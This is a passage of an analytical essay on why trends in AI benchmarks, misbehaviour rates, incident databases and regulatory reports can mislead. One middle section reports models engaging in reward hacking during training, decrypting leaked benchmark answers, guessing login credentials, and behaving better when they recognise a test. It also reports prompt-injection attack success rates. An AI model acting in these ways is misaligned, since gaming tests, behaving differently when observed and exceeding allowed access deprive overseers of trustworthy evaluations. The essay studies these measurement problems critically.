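The critic also argued that METR's method produces an exponential trend almost automatically. Each model's overall accuracy and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model were enough to recreate it. Several replies answered this part well. A METR employee, speaking personally, wrote that many other curves give the same trend. Another commenter noted that if task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale, overall accuracy and the 50% horizon carry nearly the same information. A third pointed out that solving a new task keeps a model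 on the trend line only if the model is released at the right time. The curve converts test results into horizons, and the models' release dates determine how fast those horizons grow.

In another reply, a commenter addressed the critic's doubt that human time predicts difficulty for AI on tasks longer than a minute. The commenter removed METR's very short tasks and refitted the line of success rate against task length. The slope hardly changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling of length, but the share of variation the line explained fell from 83% to 51%.

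None of these replies solves the problem of 14 tasks on subjects that developers target. If developers had always trained towards the test equally hard, every horizon would be longer but the trend would be the same. Their effort has probably grown, though, as companies have come to sell coding agents. METR's recalculation on private tasks guards against memorised answers, but not against training on similar tasks. To test for that, researchers need new tasks in fields where developers have little reason to train.

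Leaked answers are a separate problem that tends to get worse as a test ages. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the test's answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Newer models face more leaks and are better at finding them, which raises their scores. Testers can block known sources or replace exposed questions. They can also disclose suspected contamination, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic does this more fully than OpenAI or Google.

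### Which models get tested

METR had sensible reasons for not testing 19 of its 33 models on the enlarged suite. Developers had withdrawn some, others needed major changes to the agent software, and others were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Even so, the resulting series describes the leading models and shows little about AI models in general.

Time limits matter more for the newest models. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not find one. METR judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress. It based that judgement partly on background information about earlier trends, so the judgement isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

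For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and ran a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September and concern an early version of the model, but METR (2026) published them on 9 November. Plotting them at the publication date would place that version almost seven weeks too late.

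Dropping models because of their results introduces another bias. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, follows METR's rule and leaves out models with measured horizons above 16 hours. If several models really have horizons of about 16 hours, the rule keeps only those that measured low, and the fitted line is too shallow at its recent end.

### Why record scores run high

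A frontier series has the opposite bias, because a model is more likely to set a record when random error inflates its score. If every new model had a true time horizon of one hour, and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the record would still rise as testers measured more models.

| Models tested | Average record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes |
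| 2 | 73 minutes |
| 5 | 90 minutes |
| 10 | 102 minutes |
| 20 | 115 minutes |

After 20 models the record has nearly doubled, with no progress at all.

Real progress makes this bias much less important, because newer models soon beat old lucky scores. If true horizons double four times a year and METR tests ten models a year at regular intervals, the record is on average about 11% above the newest model's true horizon, or about 23% above with 20 tests a year. Moving from 10 tests a year to 20 therefore raises the record only once, by about 0.14 doublings, compared with four doublings of real growth every year. The bias matters more for a series that grows slowly or has noisy scores.

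METR's published intervals imply an error of roughly half a doubling. Much of that error comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models similarly, so the real bias is probably smaller than in this example.

If luck helped a model set a record, its score should fall on average when it is measured again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 all set records on METR's old task suite, and their horizons rose by between 7% and 55% on the enlarged one. This is mildly reassuring, but the tasks had changed too. A cleaner check would be to rerun the models on unchanged tasks, or to fit the trend to every tested model instead of only the record-holders.

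### Trends in bad behaviour

Companies also track how often their models cheat, deceive users or follow malicious instructions. A newer model may have a lower rate because it behaves better, because the test is outdated, or because the model recognises that it is being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes one such series, on rewarded cheating during training. An AI classifier searched training episodes for cases where a model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and checked whether the training process had rewarded the attempt. In a large group of coding tasks, the rate of rewarded cheating was between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1.

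That is a fall of at least half, but Anthropic cautions that each model trained on a different mix of tasks, so the results are not always comparable. The series also counts only successful cheating, and attempts were far more common. If engineers close a loophole, the rate falls even if the model tries just as often. Other measures in the same document didn't improve. When a computer task began at a login screen and Mythos 5.1 had no password, it tried to guess the credentials every time, as did every other Claude model Anthropic tested. Mythos 5.1's overall score for misaligned behaviour was slightly worse than that of Opus 5, though better than that of Mythos 5.

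An outdated test can reverse a comparison. Gray Swan, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI models, trains an automated attacker to hide malicious instructions in material that a coding agent reads. Anthropic published results from an old version of this attacker and a stronger new one, in both cases without Anthropic's additional defences against such attacks.

| Model | Old attacker succeeded | New attacker succeeded |
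|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Fable 5.1 looks over three times as vulnerable as Opus 5 to the old attacker, but clearly less vulnerable to the new one. Safeguards complicate the comparison further, because in the old test the older Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the Fable 5.1 requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1's score therefore mostly reflects Opus 4.8's behavior. Testing the same models with both attackers at least shows how much of the change comes from the test.

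Test recognition is harder to correct for. It has already interrupted one series of results, because Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder after the model often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, and that it said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

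Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also examines their internal activity. Recognising a test appeared to influence a substantive choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to figures collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If q is the share of tests in which recognition affects behaviour, the measured rate of misconduct is

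measured rate = (1 − q) × rate when unaffected + q × rate when affected

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and never in those it does. If the share of tests it recognises, q, rises from 32% to 43%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 6.8% to 5.7%, a 16% drop with no improvement in behaviour. A rise in recognition of that size could explain a small fall in the measured rate, but not a halving.

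The average may hide larger effects in the tests that matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, and that it did so far more often in scenarios such as resisting shutdown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe". Anthropic's September system card also reports that models recognized tests without putting this into words, but it reports little sign that Mythos 5.1 was deliberately underperforming.

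Researchers can measure the effect by changing what a model believes about its situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, cheating therefore fell by 40% without the line and by 87% with it. These results come from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that part of its improvement is limited to tests it can recognise.

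Anthropic has run a more direct version of this experiment by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested. With that representation suppressed, Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse, and deception rose more in Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models. cheema found almost no information in the Mythos 5.2 system card on whether recognising tests made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

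## Do incident databases show that AI harm is rising?

Most people turn to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, for evidence of AI harm outside researchers' tests of cheating and deception. Stanford's AI Index publicizes its yearly totals. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports 123 incidents in 2023, 32.3% more than in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) reports 233 in 2024, up 56.4%, and *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports 362 in 2025.

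The AI Index has no total for 2026 yet, but the AI Incident Database (AIID) numbers its records in the order editors create them, which shows how fast the catalogue is growing. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review by one of the editors, covered 101 new records for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). The next three reviews covered 108, 109 and 148. By mid-November 2026 the newest record on AIID's front page was number 1828, 210 more than at the end of July. Editors were by then adding records about 80% faster than a year earlier.

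That measures the editors' output, which includes many older events. Of the first 122 events in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026), only 41 happened in those three months. Another 31 happened earlier in 2026, 37 in 2025 and ten before that, the oldest in 2020. Three have no date.

### How an event becomes part of the count

One of the newest entries, Incident 1824, concerns a romance-scam ring in Taiwan. Prosecutors allege that it used voice-cloning software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million. The case passed through several stages before entering the database, and the yearly count can change at each stage even when the amount of actual harm does not. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes most of these difficulties from the editors' perspective.

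One fraud ring began creating dating profiles in 2022, but the public heard of it on 2 September 2026, when prosecutors indicted 57 people and a Taiwanese news agency covered the case in English. If prosecutors had never found the ring, its victims would have lost the same money, but the incident count would be one lower. More journalists covering AI, or more police looking for it, would likewise raise the count without any increase in harm.

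Someone then has to submit the story to the database. The story appeared on the database's front page about ten weeks after publication. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named submitters for more than 3,300 reports, so the habits of a few people affect what the database contains. The editors also search for incidents themselves. From February to April 2026, Atherton ran concentrated searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents that the database had missed. AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo then prompted a further search back through that country's press.

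The Kosovo search shows how much one editor's interest can affect the number of records. At least 15 of the 148 records from May to July concern Kosovo. Records on political manipulation rose from 16 in one quarter to 25 in the next, but 14 of those 25 concern Kosovo. Without them, the number would have fallen from 16 to 11. Atherton warns readers against taking such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

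Next, an editor decides whether the case qualifies as an incident. An allegation of harm is enough. A system that could cause harm but hasn't yet done so is an "issue", a category that the editors of the AI Incident Database proposed after handling more than 2,000 reports. Moving borderline cases into a new category lowers the incident count from then on. The rules may change again, because Paeth and colleagues plan to align their "issues" with the OECD's "hazards".

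Merging probably matters most. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 AIID incidents that rested on 4,743 reports, nearly five reports to an incident.

The Taiwanese ring's 20,000 victims count as one incident, as do the more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Yet AI-made airport videos of Kosovan voters count as two, one for those supporting the prime minister and one for those opposing him. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge the tension between counting a scandal as one event and counting each victim's harm separately. Neither choice is wrong, but switching from one to the other would hide any real trend.

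The editor also has to choose a date. The ring's crimes began in 2022 and the indictments came in 2026, so the same record could count toward the total for any year from 2022 to 2026. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, but they can't say when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended.

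Classification, the last step, doesn't change the total number of incidents, but every claim about types of harm depends on it. As of 2024, human annotators had applied the database's main harm taxonomy to only 214 of more than 750 incidents, and they still disagreed with one another after several rounds of clarifying the definitions.

### The latest year is always incomplete

The totals for past years grow because editors keep adding old events, a process known as backfilling. The table compares earlier counts for those years with later ones. The figures of 93 and 149 were calculated from percentages in the AI Index.

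| Year of incident | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 (June 2023) | 93 (2024 edition) |
| 2023 | 123 (2024 edition) | 149 (2025 edition) |
| 2024 | 233 (2025 edition) | 233 (2026 edition) |
| 2025 | 362 (2026 edition) | at least 399 (July 2026) |

The figure of 91 comes from Surfshark (2023), a company that sells online privacy tools. The figure of 399 adds the 37 events from 2025 that appear among the records Atherton listed for May to July 2026, on the assumption that editors removed none.

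The total for 2023 grew by 21% between two editions of the same chart. The total for 2024 apparently didn't grow, which is suspicious because editors added at least a dozen more events from 2024 between February and July 2026. The 2026 edition probably compared its new figure with the 2024 total published a year before.

If so, the headline growth rates of 56% for 2024 and 55% for 2025 come from different calculations and are similar only by coincidence. The 56% compares 2024's first count of 233 with a 2023 total that editors had had an extra year to add to. Comparing first counts gives growth of 89% for 2024 (from 123 to 233) and 55% for 2025 (from 233 to 362), so growth slowed. If the 2024 total had also grown by 21% after its first count, as the 2023 total did, it would be 282, and the rise to 362 would be only 28%.

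Comparing each year's first count is fairer, because editors have had about the same time to add cases for each year. The comparison still relies on editors working through new cases at the same speed every year. By this measure, backfilling doesn't explain the rise. It makes the newest year look too low, so a chart drawn from a single download understates recent growth.

Late entries can also create a false decline. Surfshark (2024) downloaded the data on 16 January 2024 and found 54, 33, 14 and 22 incidents in the four quarters of 2023. The company suggested that AI developers had begun to prevent incidents. By the next AI Index, the count for 2023 had risen by 26. If all 26 incidents occurred in the second half of the year, the drop from the first half to the second shrinks from 59% to 29%. Late entries could account for about half of the decline. Editors were still adding events from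 2023 in the summer of 2026.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent cases of a disease, and they estimate the missing ones from past delays. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article in TIME, reports that Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, is helping to develop a similar framework for AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page now has a chart of the lag between an event and its first news report. The delay between that report and an editor creating the record causes most of the trouble with yearly totals, and it needs a separate measurement.

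### Growth since 2022

The year 2022 is a popular but poor starting point. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student analysis on AIID's blog, attributes that year's low intake to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. It doesn't estimate how many incidents the database missed.

The choice of base year makes little difference to the growth rate of the total number of recorded incidents. Using the latest AI Index figure for each year, the total grew to 362 in 2025 at a rate of 57% a year from 2022, 56% from 2023 and 55% from 2024. But if in 2022 the database missed a third of the incidents it would normally have caught, the comparable figure for that year is about 140, and growth since then falls to 37% a year.

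Booth reports that incidents in which malicious actors used AI had risen eightfold since 2022. If a third of the 2022 incidents are missing from the data, the true rise is about fivefold. Total incidents rose 3.9-fold over roughly the same period, so the malicious share about doubled. That result is more robust, because a shortfall in 2022 that affected all types of incident equally would not change the shares.

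A second reason to be careful with 2022 is that ChatGPT came out that November. A comparison with 2022 is a reasonable way to see what changed after generative AI spread, but a bad basis for a forecast, because that change can happen only once.

Longer windows have a worse problem, because they can start before the database existed. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index reported that incidents had grown more than twentyfold since 2013, which implies six or fewer in 2013. The database didn't exist then, so people must have remembered or looked up all of those cases years later. The AI Index has also changed its source. The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023) describes an edition based on another catalogue, AIAAIC, and repeats the caution that older incidents may be underreported. That edition's figures shouldn't be combined with later ones to show a trend.

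### Do other trackers agree?

The OECD runs the main alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software collects news articles in many languages and classifies which of them describe incidents. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total, and its six-month average was 326. Stanford HAI concludes that both sources show a "consistent and sharp increase", and they do agree on the direction of change over several years.

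This agreement is weaker support than it looks because both sources depend on the press. If editors assign more reporters to AI, both counts go up. According to the monitor's OECD page, incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news.

The increase looks smaller over shorter periods. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives an average of about 330 a month for 2025. If that figure and the later 326 count the same thing, the OECD series was roughly flat before its January peak. AIID's editors also added records at a steady rate then (101, 108 and 109 a quarter), though that may only reflect how many they could handle.

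The OECD's database is ten times the size of AIID, probably partly because its scope is wider. The OECD's software has labelled a case of workers losing their jobs to AI as an incident, while the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* found no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in AIID in any year.

MIT's tracker, sometimes mentioned as a third source, holds the same records as AIID, so its yearly totals must agree with AIID's. It adds labels that use the same set of categories for every year. A language model reads the reports behind each record and assigns it a type, a cause and a severity.

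How good are the labels? For MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents and then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight models with the agreed answers. For ordered scales such as severity they used quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one rater chose level i and the other chose level j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. Squaring the gap between levels makes a disagreement of two levels count four times as much as a disagreement of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

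The two experts' agreement score was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. Several models scored at least 0.31 on severity, but their task was easier because they had to match a settled answer, while the experts had to match another person's first impression. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models scored below zero. Better instructions brought Claude Opus 4.6 up to the human standard, but the researchers developed and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents. They plan a larger study.

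One source in the AI Index, a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, doesn't depend on news coverage. In it, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents therefore became more frequent among affected organisations, but not more widespread. The survey covers harm that businesses notice, so it would miss most scams against private individuals.

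### The shift towards deepfakes, scams and chatbots

The evidence for a change in the mix of incidents is stronger than the evidence for a change in the total. Before 2023, Booth writes, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often. Since then, incidents with deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all incidents, and the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Because that rise began before 2022, it doesn't depend on the weak base year.

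Atherton grouped the same records by hand, which gives a rough check on the language model. Scams, political manipulation and sexual imagery, which mostly involve synthetic media, made up 45% of the new records from February to April 2026 and 43% from May to July. Adding the category for misuse of people's likeness and privacy brings both shares to a little over half. These results are close to the model's.

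The shift also has a plausible cause outside the data. Convincing fake video was hard to make before about 2022 and is now easy, so an undercount in the early years can't have hidden a large number of deepfake scams. This argument doesn't work for older technologies such as facial recognition, where a change in the count could easily come from a change in reporters' interest.

Editors label many of these videos only "purportedly" AI-generated, and in more than a third of incidents since 2023 the AI's developer is unknown. Atherton searched fact-checking sites in the Balkans, and such sites specialise in fake media. Searching transport regulators' files would instead have shifted the mix towards physical accidents. The May-to-July batch included a special collection of autonomous-vehicle cases, and physical accidents rose from 7 records to 18.

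The reported fall in misinformation in 2025 deserves even less trust. Booth describes the malicious-use category as including people who spread disinformation, so an AI-made political video could plausibly count as either misinformation or malicious use. A fall in misinformation and a rise in malicious use may partly reflect how the language model classified such cases.

Chatbot harm is a smaller category, and its cases take longer to be recorded. Booth reports a rise in 2025 in incidents from people's interactions with AI systems, including delusions that chatbots reinforced. In Atherton's groupings, chatbot cases made up 8% of new records in one quarter and 7% in the next. Of the ten in the later quarter with a listed date, eight date from 2024 or 2025. Many such cases become public through lawsuits or police investigations, long after the conversations took place, while a deepfake advertisement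 can be in the news within days. The newest year's data therefore undercount chatbot cases relative to scams, and an apparent fall in their share may disappear a year later.

### Are severe incidents rising too?

AIID's totals count the Dutch benefits scandal, which led a government to resign, the same as a scam in which a Florida couple with a missing puppy received a faked picture of it and a bill from a vet. A count of severe incidents would measure something more important than the total does. It should also be less sensitive to reporting, because journalists and editors rarely overlook a disaster.

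The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* lets users chart only the incidents above a chosen severity, but the findings listed beside the chart don't include a trend in severity. The nearest figure it reports is the share of incidents in the "unacceptable" class of the EU's AI Act, which has risen every year since 2022 and reached 4% in 2025, or about 14 of 362 incidents. That class covers uses the law prohibits, so it can include incidents that did little damage and exclude deaths caused by permitted uses.

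Filtering by severity can also create a false rise. Suppose ten severe incidents happen every year, and the model labels eight of them correctly but wrongly marks 5% of the milder ones as severe. The chart would show 15 severe incidents when the database has 149 incidents, and about 26 when it has 362. Severe harm would appear to have risen by about 70% when it hadn't changed, because more mild incidents were mislabelled. Experts would make such mistakes too if they agreed as weakly on severity as MIT's two reviewers did.

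Deaths need no severity scale, but the editors still have to judge whether AI contributed to them. Several recent records concern suicides after long conversations with a chatbot, and families' lawsuits allege that the conversations played a part. Paeth and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

The databases therefore don't yet show whether severe AI harm is rising as fast as the total number of recorded incidents. With a modest amount of work, several people could check by reading every record from 2021 onwards that the language model rates as severe, and a sample of the rest, without knowing the year of each. But with only 15 to 30 severe cases a year, a doubling would be barely distinguishable from chance.

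## Can incident counts be turned into rates?

Even a complete count of severe cases would not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, because people use AI far more every year. Dividing the count by a measure of exposure gives a rate. ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had more than 800 million in October 2025. The table compares that growth with AIID's yearly totals, based on the AI Index reports by Reuel and Stanford HAI.

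| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 149 | 362 | 2.4 times as many |
| ChatGPT weekly users | 100 million | 800 million | 8 times as many |
| Incidents per million weekly users | 1.49 | 0.45 | down 70% |

The fall doesn't depend much on which count one uses. It is 63% using 123 incidents for 2023, the total first published for that year, and 67% using the 399 incidents from 2025 that the database held by July 2026.

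A police force deciding how many fraud investigators to hire needs the total number of incidents, because every victim needs help no matter how many other people use AI safely, whereas a parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot needs the risk per user. Both figures in the table could be right, since the number of people harmed can rise while the risk per user falls.

The denominator also has to be the number of people who could have been harmed. Someone can be the victim of a deepfake scam without using AI, so the relevant denominator for scams is closer to the whole population. The population grew by about 2% in the two years, so recorded incidents per person rose about 2.4-fold, while incidents per ChatGPT user fell by 70%.

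### Why the rate per user is weak

Most of the incidents have little to do with ChatGPT's users. Many involve synthetic media from other companies' tools, and others involve cars or facial recognition. Chatbot cases made up 7% to 8% of Atherton's 2026 records. If their share of the 2025 total was the same, there were about 27 chatbot incidents for ChatGPT's 800 million users, and five more or fewer would change the rate by almost a fifth.

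Agents, which carry out tasks without a person directing each step, make the number of users an even worse denominator. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and a programmer who leaves twenty agents running every night each count as one weekly user. If people hand more work to agents, incidents per user can rise even when each task is as safe as before. Incidents per task or per hour of agent activity would be a better measure, but the data needed are in companies' logs.

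If the editors' capacity limits AIID's count (the numerator), recorded incidents per user will fall whenever use grows faster than the editors' output. A 70% fall in the share of incidents that reach the database would produce the same table as a 70% fall in risk.

The trend in incident rates depends on the denominator. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps*, 88% of organisations now use AI, so that share can grow by at most 14%, to 100%. If recorded incidents rise by another 55% in a year, incidents per organisation using AI will rise by at least 36%, although many of those organisations will be using AI more heavily.

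### How one company made a trend

A single large reporter can distort a count more than any choice of denominator. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American companies must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

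The rise first drew attention in mid-2025. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025) compared 6,835 AI-related reports in the first half of 2024 with 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times had already published a higher figure, 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those 485,000 reports.

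Bloomberg's reporters found out in January 2026 that the child sexual abuse material Amazon had been reporting came from data it collected for training AI models (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026, reprinted in The Star). Amazon said that none of it was AI-generated. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion over such reports to a checkbox labelled "Generative AI" on the reporting form. Companies ticked it for newly generated images, for text prompts, and for old material found in training data, and the reports looked the same unless a company added an explanation.

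Most of Amazon's reports were also wrong. Amazon scanned billions of items with deliberately loose matching and filed 1,098,047 reports. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the other 99.6%.

A fair comparison without Amazon excludes its reports from both years. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's filing unit, Amazon AI Services, submitted 30,759 reports in all of 2024.

| AI-related reports | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
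|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 67,000 | 1.5 million | 22-fold |
| Without Amazon AI Services | about 36,000 | about 400,000 | 11-fold |

The second row assumes that NCMEC had counted all of Amazon's 2024 reports as AI-related. If it counted none of them, the 2024 figure stays at 67,000 and growth is sixfold. The 2025 figure is also uncertain, because NCMEC's categories for the remaining reports add up to only about 330,000. Growth without Amazon was therefore between fivefold and elevenfold.

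That is still a steep rise, and part of it may reflect OpenAI's reporting. OpenAI filed 75,000 of the 105,000 reports that didn't come from Amazon in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated material, but NCMEC's full-year figures, published later, make that hard to defend. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate such material. NCMEC gives no matching figure for 2024, so the growth of this category, the one people care about most, is unknown.

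Companies also flag too little of the AI-generated material they submit. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies had labelled just over 11,000.

The 2026 total could mislead in the opposite direction. Amazon says it has improved its scanning and cut the false matches substantially. If its reports nearly disappear while other companies' reports double to 800,000, the total will still fall by almost half.

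Anyone who publishes a count can show how much the trend depends on the largest reporter by giving that reporter's share and recalculating the trend without its reports. This check matters for the CyberTipline as a whole, since five companies sent more than 75% of its 21.3 million reports in 2025.

### How laws make steps

A new reporting duty can suddenly raise a count. The REPORT Act of 2024 required American platforms to report child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) puts platforms' trafficking reports at 8,480 in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise directly to the Act and regards the new figure as a more realistic picture of the crime. Trafficking may also have increased, but we can't tell from these two counts.

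#### Crashes of automated vehicles

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, or Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a person stays responsible. The system must have been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) narrowed the reporting requirement from 16 June 2025. The earlier criteria in this table come from NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

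| Type of crash | Reportable before 16 June 2025? | Reportable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Yes | Yes, within five days |
| Vehicle towed, automated driving | Yes | Yes, within five days |
| Vehicle towed, Level 2 | Yes | No, unless the first row applies |
| Automated driving, damage above $1,000 | Yes | Yes, monthly |
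| Automated driving, damage up to $1,000, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | Yes | Yes, monthly |
| Automated driving, damage up to $1,000, and another vehicle hit it | Yes | No |

Several companies also no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 100 crashes a month, of which 25 are light bumps from other drivers, and two companies each used to report the same ten of the other 75. Under the new rules, the light bumps and duplicates drop out and the number of reports falls from 110 to 75, or by 32%, with no change in how the cars drive.

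NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) kept these criteria unchanged in May 2026. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable automated-driving crashes a year, whereas Espeland (2026) found 1,493 in the four years to June 2025, counting only the most automated systems. So the yearly count will probably be much higher than before, even with the narrower rules.

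NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so an increase in reported crashes won't show whether the cars are getting worse. NHTSA declined commenters' requests to collect mileage because it uses the reports to spot defects early, not to compare companies. Researchers can calculate crash rates only where mileage is available from another source, such as Waymo, which publishes its own.

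#### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act will add another series of incident reports. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, within 10 days if someone died, and within 2 days in the most severe cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In September 2025 the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still gave August 2026 as the starting date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still shows that date.

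The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and changed the date. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Any count of these reports will therefore step up in late 2027 and again in summer 2028.

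The reports will also go to more than one place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office will receive some of them. Under Article 73, companies that already report under equivalent EU rules will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A total taken from national authorities alone will miss incidents reported elsewhere.

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The office must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. With so few developers and so high a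 threshold, the yearly number may stay at or near zero, too low to show a trend.

### Counting only events too severe to miss

Meteorologists had a similar problem with tornadoes. US records contain about 480 a year from the 1950s and about 1,200 a year since the 1990s. Most of the increase is in the weakest category, which often does little damage and which radar, organised spotters and phone cameras now detect. People usually noticed stronger tornadoes even in the 1950s, and the records contain roughly 500 of those a year, with no clear long-term trend.

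The method needs a severity scale that doesn't change. Researchers rated many older tornadoes decades later from newspaper accounts and probably rated some too high. As a result, the number of strong tornadoes appears to drop in the 1970s, when surveyors began rating tornadoes soon after they happened.

Automated-driving data can already support a count limited to severe incidents. Both versions of NHTSA's order required reports of crashes that involved a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment, so an analyst can remove duplicates and count these crashes before and after the order changed in June 2025. That gives a consistent total, but not a rate. Reporting is still imperfect, because manufacturers whose cars transmit crash data learn of more crashes than others do. AIID can't yet support such a count because raters disagree too much about which incidents are severe.

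### Marking a change of method

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 5,076 attacks in 2011 and 8,522 in 2012, a 68% rise. Around the start of 2012, the university's own team took over data collection and began using software to search far more news articles. The maintainers warn that part of the rise comes from the new method.

An analyst can allow for a step by fitting

log(count) = a + b·t + s·D

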